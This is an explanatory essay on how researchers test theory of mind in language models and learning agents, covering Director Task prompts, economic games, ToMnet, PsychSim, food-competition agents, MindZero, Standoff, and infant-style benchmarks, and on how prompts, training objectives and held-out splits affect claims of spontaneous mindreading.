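Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer-30B return their reasoning traces, so the researchers could compare what the models wrote with what they chose. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to sort the traces by how the model had interpreted "the largest block". Two people who didn't know the hypothesis each sorted 36 of the traces. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra on all 36 and the other on 34.

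Qwen looked for the largest block in its own view in 39 per cent of traces with the question and 12 per cent without it. The type of error also changed. Without the question, Qwen chose the hidden block 199 times. In 114 of those traces it wrote, wrongly, that the director could see the block, and in 83 it didn't state whether the director could see it. With the question, Qwen chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of those traces it wrote that the director could not see the block.

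The question seems to have removed one kind of error and added more of another. Without the question, Qwen usually went wrong because it misjudged the director's view or didn't mention it. When it went wrong after being asked, it had worked out her view but didn't act on it. A trace isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, and the GPT models returned none, so this is evidence about Qwen and only a suggestion about the others.

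Muse Glimmer's errors had a simpler source, a mistaken idea of what the director could see. In 160 of the 163 cases where it was asked the question and chose a hidden block, its trace included the claim that she could see the block. This is a different failure from having the right idea and not using it.

### Whether the hidden block was a wrong answer

The director might know about a block she can't see, for instance because she put it there. In that case, "the largest block" could refer to it. Keysar's procedure rules this out for human participants, but the basic prompt in Guo and colleagues' study doesn't, so some of the hidden-block choices might be defensible.

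The researchers then added one sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the blocks she can't see and so refers only to blocks she can see. Without this sentence, the six GPT models had given a correct report but chosen a hidden block in 11 to 83 per cent of replies. With it, the rate fell below 1 per cent in every model that received the sentence. In the three models tested with and without the question about the director's view, asking it now changed hidden-block choices by between −0.9 and 3.0 percentage points.

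Even so, the GPT models chose the right block in only 53 to 96 per cent of replies. When they chose wrongly, they mostly picked the visible block with the highest number, so some of them again seem to have confused size with number. Both halves of the sentence were also needed. With only the half about her knowledge, GPT-5.6-Luna still gave a correct report but chose a hidden block in 16.3 per cent of replies.

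The sentence makes the right answer indisputable, but it also tells the model the conclusion that the task is meant to test, so a model that succeeds may only be following a stated rule. It would be better to state a fact from which the model can draw the conclusion itself. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in a sample prompt for their own Director Task by saying that the person giving instructions has never seen the grid before. The older OpenAI models they tested still had trouble. Accuracy for o3 fell from 98 to 59 per cent when the person couldn't see one of the items that fitted the description.

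### When asking helps

An earlier study, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect. It tested nine models on 12 scenes containing coloured blocks with letters on them, with three trials of each scene. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. One prompt asked only which block to move. Another asked which blocks the director could see and then which block to move.

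The models were right 12.0 per cent of the time without the question and 59.3 per cent of the time with it. A reminder also helped in SimpleToM.

The averages hide large differences between models. Without the question, the nine models were correct in 13 of 108 results (12 scenes each), and Gemini 3.0 Pro produced 12 of those 13. When asked the question first, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct scenes, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 1 to 2, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. When Zhang and colleagues removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table, all seven models retested chose the right block in at least 11 of the 12 scenes. The failures therefore weren't due to an inability to see the blocks or to understand "largest".

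Both studies tested GPT-5.5. Asking the question raised its score from 0 to 10 correct scenes out of 12 in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but lowered its correct choices from 92.9 to 79.9 per cent in the study by Guo and colleagues. Whether asking helps or harms therefore does not depend on the model alone.

Nobody has established why the results differ. The studies used different labels, scenes and wording. I suspect reasoning also matters. The models in the later study could reason before they answered, so many of them would have considered the director's view without being asked about it. In the earlier study, models may have worked out that view only when answering the question. Most of them also got nothing right without the question, so it could not lower their scores, while most of the GPT models in the later study had little room to improve.

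Small changes in wording can affect a model's answers. Prunty and colleagues had the director ask for the topmost or bottommost item of some kind, either "from your point of view" or "from my point of view". The two people face each other across an upright grid, so top and bottom are the same for both and the right answer doesn't change. GPT-4o still fell from 86 to 62 per cent correct when the phrase was "from my point of view", while the other three models changed by less than 3 points. If the baseline and the version with the question also differed in such a phrase, the phrase's effect would look like an effect of the question.

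So a tester can't correct an old score by adding or subtracting a standard amount for the question's effect. The baseline has to come from the same model on the same test.

### Predicting an opponent before choosing

A question can also improve a score without giving the model any useful knowledge of the other player. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an economic game in which the model plays an employee and a computer program plays the employer. In each of 150 rounds, the employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking if it doesn't. The program tracks the employee's past choices and takes into account what the employee expects it to do.

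In both conditions, the model was given the rules, the payoffs and the last ten rounds, and was asked to make a choice. In one condition, it was also asked to predict the employer's move before choosing. The table gives the average payoff per round in cents.

| Model | Choice only | Prediction first | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
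| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – | – |

All three models that received the instruction earned more with it, including Gemini, whose predictions were worse than guessing. This is possible because of how the game paid. The paper's formulas and payoffs imply that the employee earned 50 cents for a move that suited the employer's choice and nothing otherwise, so a player who tossed a coin would average 25 cents whatever the employer did.

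Without the instruction, the models did much worse than a coin flip because they were predictable. DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, so the employer could learn to inspect them. With the instruction, DeepSeek worked in 40 per cent of rounds and did as well as a coin flip, while Gemini still did worse. GPT-4.1 worked in 47 per cent of rounds and was the only model that did better than a coin flip and the only one whose predictions were better than chance.

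The higher payoff for DeepSeek and Gemini therefore shows that the instruction changed their behaviour, but not that they understood the employer. Telling them to vary their moves might have worked equally well. A control like the question about the number of blocks could have shown whether the prediction itself mattered, but the study did not include one.

The paper also describes the instruction in two ways. The methods section says that the model made a prediction and then its own choice, while a figure caption says that the model was asked for a prediction instead of a choice, and that the prediction then determined the best move. If the caption is right, the researchers replaced the model's decision with a move based on its prediction, so the payoffs can't be used to measure how a question changes a model's own next action.

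GPT-5 is the most informative case for unasked reasoning. It earned 26.6 cents without the instruction, which was not significantly different from what the human participants earned. It reasons before answering by default, and nobody told it to use that reasoning to predict the employer. But the payoff gave it an incentive to do this, so the result shows at most goal-driven use of theory of mind.

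### What a fitted strategy can show

Sohail and colleagues also tried to infer how each player was choosing. They took several simple mathematical strategies, adjusted each to fit the player's moves, and checked which one predicted those moves best. A reinforcement learner repeats whatever has paid off and ignores the opponent. Fictitious play estimates from past rounds how likely the opponent is to make each move. Influence play also considers how the player's own last move will change what the opponent expects. The employee's estimate *P* of the chance that the employer won't inspect changes after each round:

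new *P* = old *P* + η × (employer's move − old *P*) + κ × (own move − what the employer expected)

Here the employer's move counts as 1 for not inspecting and 0 for inspecting, and the employee's move counts as 1 for working and 0 for shirking. The weights η and κ set how much each surprise matters. If κ is zero, the employee ignores its own influence on the employer, and the formula becomes fictitious play.

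Influence play fitted the human participants best, and it fitted GPT-5 best without an instruction to predict. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, reinforcement learning was the best fit without the instruction. When told to predict first, GPT-4.1 was best fitted by influence play and DeepSeek by fictitious play. Without the instruction, no learning strategy fitted Gemini's moves better than a fixed rate of working, but with it, the moves fitted influence play.

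The best-fitting model of a player may still fit poorly. When the researchers used the fitted reinforcement learner to simulate DeepSeek without the instruction, it worked in 66 per cent of rounds, while DeepSeek itself worked in 1.4 per cent. DeepSeek is more accurately described as almost always shirking than as a reinforcement learner. For GPT-5, simulated influence play reproduced the rate of working and the payoff but changed moves less often. Influence play was also the best fit for Gemini, whose predictions were worse than chance, so being best fit by a sophisticated model doesn't show that a player had an accurate idea of its opponent.

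In a second game, DeepSeek and GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters in place of the usual names, against programs that reasoned about the other player to different depths. Without being told to predict, GPT-5 beat the human average against every program and did better as the programs became more sophisticated. Asking DeepSeek to predict first didn't significantly change its overall payoff, although its results fell less steeply against the more sophisticated programs. Its best-fitting strategy changed from one that adjusts to the opponent's depth of reasoning to fictitious play, which is simpler. This is another reason for caution, because the instruction that seemed to make DeepSeek more strategic as an employee had the opposite effect here.

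## Finding the question built into the training objective

Training can build a question into a system, and it stays there even if a tester removes it from the prompt. Suppose a developer shows a program millions of recordings of shoppers and, after each one, adjusts the program to better predict which shelf the shopper will walk to next. The developer then plays it a new recording with no instructions, and it predicts that a woman will walk to the shelf where the shop kept the coffee until last night. Nobody asked what she believes or even where she will go, but because the program only ever predicts the next shelf, playing it a recording has the same effect as asking "Where will she go next?"

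Gurney and colleagues object to some apparent cases of spontaneous theory of mind on these grounds. How much the objection weakens a claim depends on what the training objective scores. The table lists four kinds of objective, from most to least direct.

| What the objective scores | Example | The question it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about mental states | A network learns to say where a story character thinks an object is. | What does she believe? |
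| Predictions of others' behaviour | A network learns to predict another agent's next move. | What will she do? |
| The system's own success, when it depends on what others see or know | A robot earns reward for taking food that a rival can't see. | What should I do? |
| Predictions of text on any subject | A language model learns to predict the next word. | What comes next? |

Only the objective in the top row directly scores the system's answer about a mental state. In the other rows, inferring a mental state is at most a useful step toward what is scored. The lower a system's row, the more it had to learn on its own that mental states are relevant. The order is rough, because a developer can design a reward that provides almost as much information about mental states as a label does. A commercial assistant usually belongs in more than one row, because it goes through several kinds of training.

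### What ToMnet sees and predicts

The argument over built-in questions has mostly been about ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained to predict the actions of artificial agents it observes (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). The agents move around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects. In the experiments relevant here, they are small neural networks that have already learned their own task by reinforcement learning. An agent earns one point for reaching a subgoal, a square marked with a star, and another for then reaching its favourite object. Reaching any other object ends the episode without the second point. Most of the agents can see only part of the grid.

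ToMnet sees the whole grid and every move. It doesn't see how far an agent can see, what the agent earns points for, or anything inside the agent's network. It consists of three networks:

1. The character net reads several of the agent's past episodes and condenses them into a few numbers, which can capture such things as its favourite object.
2. The mental state net reads the current episode up to the present moment and produces a second summary.
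3. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current grid. It gives a probability for each of the agent's five possible moves (four directions and staying put), for each object the agent might consume, and for the squares where it will spend the rest of the episode.

The name "mental state net" describes the researchers' intention. Nothing in the training checks whether its output corresponds to a mental state. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, and for the next move the loss is:

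loss = −log(probability ToMnet gave to the move the agent actually made)

If ToMnet gave that move a probability of 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69, using natural logarithms. At 90 per cent the loss is 0.11, and if all five moves got equal probability it is 1.61. The full loss adds similar terms for the objects and the squares, and none of the terms refers to a belief.

Both summaries improved the predictions. In one experiment, the agents differed in eyesight and memory, and ToMnet predicted the moves of agents it had not been trained on. The average loss was 1.12 without either summary, 0.98 with only the mental state net, 0.86 with only the character net, and 0.73 with both. At a loss of 0.73, ToMnet typically gave the move the agent made a probability of about 48 per cent, compared with 33 per cent at a loss of 1.12.

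### Objects that move out of sight

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues sometimes moved objects in the grid out of the agents' sight. Whenever an agent stepped on the star, there was a 10 per cent chance that the four objects would instantly swap places. These agents had a memory but could see only two squares in every direction, so they missed swaps that happened farther away. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 such agents and tested it on 40 others, showing it four past episodes of each.

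The main test resembles the Sally-Anne play. An agent that likes blue passes the blue object, walks away to reach the star, and would normally turn back. While it is on the star, the objects may swap. The researchers measured how much the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

reduction = (probability without swap − probability with swap) ÷ probability without swap

If an agent would turn back 80 per cent of the time without a swap and 20 per cent with one, the relative reduction is 75 per cent. When the agents could see the swap, their probability of turning back fell sharply. When they couldn't see it, the probability stayed the same, and they headed for a place the blue object had left. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern, even though its input included every swap.

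The researchers had scripted the agents' route in that test, so they also compared predictions with and without a swap in randomly generated mazes. ToMnet again predicted that nearby swaps would matter more than distant ones, but it didn't learn a sharp limit to the agents' sight and gave distant swaps more influence than they really had. This looks like a mild form of the egocentric error in the Director Task, since ToMnet made predictions as though the agent had some access to information that only ToMnet received.

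ToMnet predicted that a distant, unseen swap would make no difference to the agent's next move. It also correctly predicted that the swap would change where the agent went later, once the agent had a chance to discover it and correct its course. A network that ignored everything far from the agent would make only the first prediction.

The most surprising result came from a second round of training, in which the researchers trained ToMnet on the same kinds of agent in mazes where the objects never swapped. When they then gave it the test with swaps, its predictions were much the same as after the first round. It had learned to predict how agents behave after a swap they haven't seen, without being trained on any swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that this ability can come from watching competent agents that can't see everything, because even those agents' ordinary movements depend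 on what they have seen. They don't attribute it to any special feature of the network.

### The version that reports beliefs

ToMnet as described so far can't say what an agent believes, so Rabinowitz and colleagues built another version that can. First they needed labels. They had trained the agents to produce, alongside each move, a probability for every place an object might be. There are 122 possibilities for each object, the 121 squares and "absent". ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agent's movements alone. The added loss compares the two sets of probabilities:

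belief loss = −Σ (agent's probability for a place × log of ToMnet's probability for that place), summed over all places and objects

This version correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would report more false beliefs. It belongs in the top row of the table because it was trained to predict beliefs, with the correct answer given in every example. The false-belief experiment with the star belongs in the second row. Only the version of ToMnet trained without belief labels can count as evidence of spontaneous belief reasoning.

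Even there, some labels were used. The agents that ToMnet observed were also trained to estimate where the objects were, with the true locations as the answers. ToMnet never received those estimates in the second-row version, but the extra training may have helped the agents keep track of objects, making their behaviour easier to explain by beliefs.

Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the labelled method would work outside the grid. It needs access to other minds during training, which nobody has when those minds are human, and no one could label every belief a person holds.

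### Does one type of question count as a prompt?

Gurney and colleagues object that ToMnet only ever predicts what an agent will do next. They also argue that its view of the entire grid, during training and testing, shows it what to pay attention to.

The point about the view is weak, because seeing everything doesn't direct ToMnet to what the agent doesn't know. If anything, it makes the task harder. Like a child asked where Sally will look, ToMnet has to set aside what only it saw, which here is the swaps.

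The objection about the single question is stronger, but the training without swaps is a good reply to it. ToMnet was trained to predict behaviour, never beliefs, and it still learned to distinguish what an agent could have seen from what was there. Gurney and colleagues worry that a model can learn the expected answer to a familiar kind of question, but that doesn't fully apply here because this training contained no examples of the test situation.

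ToMnet is trained only to answer an applied question, like the one about whether Mary will pay for the mouldy chips. It shows that a network can learn to take account of what an agent knows without labels for that knowledge. It can't show that a network would attend to another agent while doing a different task, because ToMnet has no other task. Aru and Vicente (2018) make a similar complaint in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, pointing out that ToMnet never acts in its world, "so it can hardly be called an agent".

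Their paper can also be used to defend ToMnet. Newborn babies prefer to look at faces, and Aru and Vicente suggest that such inborn preferences help infants learn about other minds. They recommend building something similar into machines. If any built-in push towards other agents ruled out spontaneous theory of mind, people couldn't have it either. Gurney and colleagues' objection is therefore a better reason to require researchers to describe the push than to reject every system that has one.

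### Designed-in reasoning in PsychSim

In PsychSim, the simulation platform that Gurney and colleagues use as their other example, the developers write the reasoning about other agents into the program. Marsella, Pynadath and Read, in *PsychSim*, illustrate this with a school in which the agents are a bully, a victim, a group of onlookers and a teacher. Before acting, an agent simulates how the others would respond to each of its possible actions over a fixed number of steps, then chooses the action whose result best serves its goals. The developers also gave each agent the false belief that the others hardly look ahead. This saves computing time and, in their view, makes the agents more like real people.

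The number of steps is called the horizon, and a researcher can change it with one line of code. Sequeira's *Source code for psychsim.examples.forward_planning_tom* shows the effect of changing the horizon in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. The agents choose freely only on the first move. After that, the rules make both defect forever if either has defected, and keep cooperating otherwise.

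Suppose an agent expects its partner to open by cooperating, and looks *h* rounds ahead:

- Cooperating costs 1 point a round, for a total of −*h*.
- Defecting costs nothing in the opening round and 2 points in each later one, for a total of −2(*h* − 1).

With a horizon of 1, cooperating totals −1 and defecting totals 0, so the agent defects. With a horizon of 2, both total −2, and it chooses at random. With a horizon of 3, cooperating totals −3 and defecting totals −4, so it cooperates, as it does with any longer horizon. The same agents would never cooperate with a horizon of 1, though someone watching two of them with a horizon of 3 might think they understood each other's reactions.

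A PsychSim agent needs no question at run time and no training to consider other agents, because its program makes it simulate them before every action, whether or not their reactions matter. This meets part of the definition of automatic use, but that finding means little when the designer wrote the step in. Although the designer decides that the agent will model others, the models themselves don't have to stay fixed. In *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind*, Gurney, Marsella and colleagues (2021) explain that a researcher can start an agent with a few simple models of other agents and let it add new ones when none of them explains what it observes.

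### Rewarding an agent for its own success

Aru and Vicente ask what the training objective for reasoning about minds should be. In vision, recognising objects is a fairly clear objective, but nobody has an equally clear one for understanding people. Aru and Vicente propose competition over food, where an agent has its own interest and its success depends partly on what another agent can see.

They took the idea from experiments in which Brian Hare and colleagues put food between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee. The dominant animal almost always gets food that both can see. When one piece was out of the dominant's sight, the subordinate got more food.

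Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a simple version in a grid. Only the subordinate moves and learns. The dominant stands still, facing one of four directions, and sees everything in the half of the grid in front of it. The rewards are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eating food that the dominant can't see | +1,000 |
| Eating food that the dominant can see | −1,000 |
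| Each time step | −0.1 |

The subordinate's network has a memory and receives the positions of the food and the dominant whenever they are in its own view, along with the direction the dominant is facing. Training lasted 20 million steps, and an episode ended when the subordinate ate the food or after 100 steps.

The best version described the scene from the subordinate's position and used moves such as "forward" and "left". The agent ate the food in 93.4 per cent of cases where this was safe and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of cases where it wasn't. The second figure means little without the first, since an agent that never ate would score 100 per cent on it. The three versions that used a map-like view, compass directions, or both did worse. In one of them, the agent ate safe food only 32.6 per cent of the time.

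#### A reward that works like a label

When the subordinate ate, the program checked whether the food was in the dominant's view, then subtracted 1,000 points if it was and added 1,000 if it was not. The sign of the reward therefore indicated whether the dominant could see the food, although the subordinate was never told this directly. A subordinate chimpanzee would instead be punished by a rival that noticed the theft and responded, so it would have to learn what rivals notice from how they behave.

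Labash and colleagues also trained nearly the same network to answer that question directly, with correct labels and no need to move. This reversed the ranking of the two kinds of view. With the map-like view, the network exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after four passes through the data, while with the subordinate's own view it reached only about 83 per cent after twenty. The view that made the question easiest to answer did not produce the best agent, so success with labels is a poor guide to what an agent will learn from reward.

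A much simpler policy could explain the good results. There were no obstacles, so whether the dominant could see the food depended only on where the two were and which way the dominant faced. If the dominant faces north, for example, food to its south is safe. An agent can follow four such rules, one for each direction, without any idea that the dominant sees. If an arrow had replaced the dominant and the rewards had stayed the same, the subordinate should have learned the same behaviour. The dominant also never had a chance to see the food and then look away, so the task can't separate what the dominant sees from what it knows.

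The researchers also fitted a linear decoder, a simple statistical model, to predict from a network's internal activity whether the dominant could see the food. It worked reliably in three of the four versions, which shows that those networks had combined the positions and the direction. The four rules would also require combining them.

Psychologists use "level 1 perspective taking" for working out what somebody else can see. Children and chimpanzees manage such tasks without practice. Labash and colleagues suggest the more modest label "level 0" for agents that show the same behaviour only after thousands of episodes of the same task. The label is useful for other systems too, because it describes both the behaviour and the training.

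### Training without labels in MindZero

The absence of mental-state labels doesn't make a system's reasoning unprompted. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models, some of which also take images, to infer people's goals and beliefs without any such labels. The model receives a record of what a person has done so far and writes several hypotheses about that person's mental state, each with a probability. A separate planning program or a larger language model then estimates how likely those actions would be if each hypothesis were true. The model earns reward for hypotheses that explain the actions well:

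reward = Σ *q* × log(*L* × *P*) − Σ *q* × log *q*

Here *q* is the probability the model assigns to a hypothesis, *L* is the likelihood of the person's actions if that hypothesis is true, and *P* is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. The last term rewards the model for spreading probability over several hypotheses.

Suppose somebody takes a plate from a cupboard, and the model proposes that she is either laying the table or preparing food. If the two goals were equally plausible beforehand and her actions have a likelihood of 0.4 under the first and 0.1 under the second, the reward is highest when the model gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Leaving out the equal *P* terms, the reward is then −0.69, compared with −0.92 for either complete certainty about the table or an even split. The formula therefore trains the model to give probabilities that match the evidence,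 without needing a record of what the person really wanted.

The training worked well in most cases. Zhang and colleagues measured speedup, the time a person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one. In simulated household tasks, help guided by Qwen3-4B gave a speedup of 2.3 per cent before the training and 19.1 per cent after. In a study with 12 human participants, the speedup rose from 2.6 per cent before the training to 19.7 per cent after.

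The software repeatedly prompts the model for hypotheses about the "human's overall goal". The help looks spontaneous to the person in the kitchen only because the helper fetches a plate without being asked. The household prompt lists five possible tasks, such as setting the table, and specifies a format with slots for the task, the objects and their destination. In the question-answering tests, the model has to choose between two statements about what a person thinks or wants. MindZero's training therefore requires answers about mental states as directly as the labelled version of ToMnet does, and differs only in where the score comes from.

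The training also had some less obvious sources of information. In the household tasks, a large language model judged how plausible each goal was, which stopped the smaller model from earning reward by listing every object in the kitchen. One of the trained models, Llama-3.2-3B, couldn't produce hypotheses in the required format, so the researchers first had it imitate a larger model's answers. Those answers taught it to write down a goal, though they weren't mental-state labels.

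Zhang and colleagues say that predicting the next word, unlike their method, doesn't explicitly teach a model to infer the mental states behind behaviour. Kosinski thinks it may do so indirectly. In 2018 Aru and Vicente thought that training on huge collections of text would never produce agents that communicate meaningfully with people, a prediction that now looks wrong. Gurney and colleagues' objection is weakest for next-word prediction, because the task covers every kind of text and gives little hint that a particular character's belief matters. The objection becomes stronger if post-training adds questions about beliefs or rewards the model for noticing them.

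### What a report has to disclose

The cases above suggest what a report should state about training before a reader can judge the word "spontaneous":

- What quantity each stage of training improved, and how the developers calculated it. If a reward depends on what somebody else sees or believes, as the food reward did, the report should say so.
- Whether any training answer named a mental state, including answers used to train other parts of the experiment, such as the agents that ToMnet watched.
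- The exact prompts and answer formats used in training, along with any examples the system imitated beforehand. The same goes for prompts that software sends to the model while it is helping someone.
- Which facts the system received ready-made. Labash and colleagues' subordinate, for instance, didn't have to work out which way the dominant was facing.
- Any model of other agents that the designers wrote in, and its settings, such as PsychSim's horizon.
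- How often the training included somebody who was mistaken, and how closely those cases resembled the test.
- How much of the training had nothing to do with other minds. A system that needed to consider another agent in every episode has had no practice in noticing when it matters.

Developers can also retrain the system without the suspected question, just as the no-question baseline removes the question from a prompt. ToMnet's training without swaps is a partial example because it removed the mistaken agents but kept the question about their next move. For the food task, researchers could give the subordinate 1,000 points for eating whether or not the dominant is watching, then check whether the decoder can still find the dominant's view in the network. If it can, the network represents that view without being rewarded for it, although this wouldn't show that the network uses it. Retraining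 takes little compute in a grid. For a large language model, it is realistic mainly for post-training, where a developer could leave out the examples and rewards that concern people's beliefs, then give the original and retrained models the same unprompted test.

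## Choosing training data and held-out tests

A score on a held-out test is hard to interpret without knowing how the test cases differ from the training cases. Suppose a developer trains an office assistant on thousands of stories in which somebody misses a room change, and rewards it for warning that person and nobody else. The assistant then scores 95 per cent on cases it has never met. Any of these sets of cases could have produced that score:

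| New test cases | What differs from training | What 95 per cent would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Other people miss other room changes | Names and details | The assistant only memorised the training stories |
| Somebody misses a new deadline or a price rise | Subject | It only learned when to mention rooms |
| Somebody sat through the announcement wearing headphones | How the person came to be out of date | It only checks who was absent |
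| Somebody heard about the change, but a colleague later told her, wrongly, that it was off | The source of the false belief | It only looks for events that people missed |

A high score is more impressive on cases lower in the table, but a low score there also counts less against the assistant, because distant cases usually differ in other ways too, such as longer stories or unfamiliar words, and any of these could cause the failure. An assistant that failed on the cases in the top row would have learned almost nothing useful.

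### Withholding kinds of case in Standoff

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) presents a task that lets a researcher control exactly which kinds of case a system sees in training. It resembles the food task that Labash and colleagues gave their subordinate agent, except that the food is hidden and the rival can be mistaken about it.

The learner faces an opponent across five boxes. A large treat and a small one go into the boxes, one at a time, and may then move to other boxes. The learner sees all of this, but a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. Each then chooses a box, and if they choose the same one, the opponent gets there first. The opponent goes to the box where it last saw the largest treat it knows about. The learner should take the best treat that the opponent will leave.

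One of the harder cases runs as follows:

1. The large treat goes into box A while the wall blocks the opponent's view.
2. The small treat goes into box B in full view of the opponent.
3. The wall goes up again, and the two treats swap places.
4. The opponent believes that there is only a small treat and that it is in box B. It goes to B, which now holds the large one.
5. The learner should go to box A and take the small treat.

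A learner with the rule "take the large treat if the opponent hasn't seen it" would go to box B and get nothing.

The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which makes nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues also ran each combination with the opponent removed, giving 18 kinds of case and 47,040 different trials. They used a small neural network that could remember sequences of images but had no special parts for reasoning about others. In training, they scored it only on its choice of box, not on any statement about what the opponent believed.

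When the researchers trained the network on every kind of case, it chose correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. They then trained it on all the cases without an opponent, plus those where the opponent knew where both treats were. It again did well on those kinds of case, but poorly when the opponent was mistaken or hadn't seen a treat. Across the different training sets, the network was nearly perfect on withheld cases where the correct treat was usually the same size as in training, and its accuracy was low on the other withheld cases.

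The training data makes this failure less surprising. The correct choice was always the large treat when there was no opponent and the small one when the opponent was fully informed. A network could therefore get a perfect score just by checking whether an opponent was there, and nothing in its training showed that the wall mattered. The chimpanzees in the experiments that inspired Standoff would already have known something about what others can see. The result shows that the network didn't learn about belief from training cases that gave it no reason to.

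When Michelson and colleagues trained networks on a single kind of case without an opponent, most did badly on the other kinds without an opponent, although the large treat was always the right choice. These failures had nothing to do with other minds, so the networks must have had trouble following the treats through unfamiliar sequences of moves. A researcher who held out only cases with an opponent could easily have blamed all the errors on a lack of theory of mind.

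### Learning about others from one's own experience

A system that could work out what others believe from its own experience of seeing and believing would need far less training on other minds. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda tested this idea in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* by dividing the Standoff task into parts. Their program has separate modules for what the learner sees, what it believes and which box it chooses, and a matching set for the opponent. With hand-written rules in every module, the program always chose the right box.

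The researchers then replaced individual modules with small neural networks, trained only on whether the final choice was right. The networks that identified treats for the learner performed well on new kinds of cases. The network that detected when the opponent's view was blocked did worst. After training on only the simpler cases, the system with this network chose the right box in 40 to 52 per cent of the most complex cases, which included all the false-belief cases, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

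The training data again explains part of this. If the opponent in training always ends up with true beliefs, a module that always represents the opponent as seeing everything leads to the right choice every time. The network gets no signal that this is wrong until it is run against an opponent who has missed something.

Michelson and colleagues also borrowed from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. They made the learner's and opponent's modules share adjustable numbers, so that whatever the program learned about its own beliefs would also apply to the opponent's. In some versions, they hid parts of the scene from the learner during training so that it would have experience of not seeing everything. Neither change consistently improved results on the withheld cases.

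### Machine versions of infant tests

Two benchmarks from 2021 adapt the violation-of-expectation method to machines. They test whether a model understands goals and preferences, which psychologists regard as a foundation for understanding beliefs, but they don't test beliefs themselves.

In the familiarisation phase of a typical test from *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), the model watches a shape move to the same one of two objects eight times. The objects then swap places, and the shape goes either to the object it has always chosen or to the other object, which is now in the old place. The model predicts what will happen at each step, and its surprise is its largest prediction error. It passes if its surprise is greater when the shape goes to the other object. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

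BIB comes with 28,000 training episodes, which show only expected outcomes. Some show a shape consistently choosing the same one of two objects right beside it, and others show a shape travelling to a single object. To pass the preference test, a model has to combine what these episodes show separately and predict that a shape will travel to the object it prefers.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks whose design draws on ToMnet. The networks learned the training tasks but scored 26, 48 and 48 per cent on the preference test. The two at chance tended to predict that the shape would go to the nearer object. The third scored below chance because it predicted that the shape would return to the old place. All three predicted efficient routes well, but two were at or near chance at distinguishing a shape that had always moved efficiently from one that had taken needless detours.

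The researchers chose the largest prediction error as their measure because the alternatives gave lower scores. This choice favours the models, which makes their failure on preferences more convincing. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, later gave BIB to 11-month-old infants, who did expect actions to be directed towards objects.

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, used 3D animations in four scenarios, such as choosing between two objects or taking an efficient path around a wall. Each scenario has several types of trial. For every familiarisation phase there is an expected video and a surprising one, and the score is:

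accuracy = pairs in which the surprising video got the higher surprise rating ÷ all pairs

The researchers compared ToMnet-G and BIPaCK. ToMnet-G, an extension of ToMnet, learns to predict the agent's path, and its surprise score is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. BIPaCK uses a built-in planner and physics simulator to infer the agent's preferences and costs. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. Individual people scored 91%.

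| Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| Every type of trial | 90 | 96 |
| One type left out, then used as the test | 65 | 94 |
| One whole scenario left out, then used as the test | 71 | 94 |

ToMnet-G did about as well as a person on the types of trial it was trained on and much worse on other types. Its worst result, 5 per cent, came when training left out trials in which the agent either took a possible path past a wall or moved straight through it. ToMnet-G nearly always gave the possible path the higher surprise score, which reflects a failure to learn that walls are solid rather than a failure to understand minds.

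ToMnet-G did slightly better when tested on a scenario left out of training than on a left-out type of trial. Shu and colleagues trained a separate network on each scenario when they left out a type, but when they left out a scenario, they trained one network on the other three. That more varied training may have made up for the greater difference between training and test.

The score of 90 per cent on familiar trials also partly reflects a shortcut. ToMnet-G scored 100 per cent on the two types of preference trial where the less desired object was behind the harder obstacle, but only 57 and 67 per cent on the two types where both objects were equally hard to reach. Shu and colleagues conclude that it had learned that agents avoid hard obstacles, a rule that gives the right answer on the first two types whatever the agent prefers.

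BIPaCK generalised well because its designers had already supplied the relevant concepts. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, also built the relevant concepts into their program for BIB. It assumes that agents have preferences and vary in efficiency, and it scored between 94.9 and 99.7 per cent on every part of the benchmark. This shows that those concepts are enough to solve the tests but, as with PsychSim, not that a system would arrive at them by itself.

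### Kosinski, Ullman and the transparent bag

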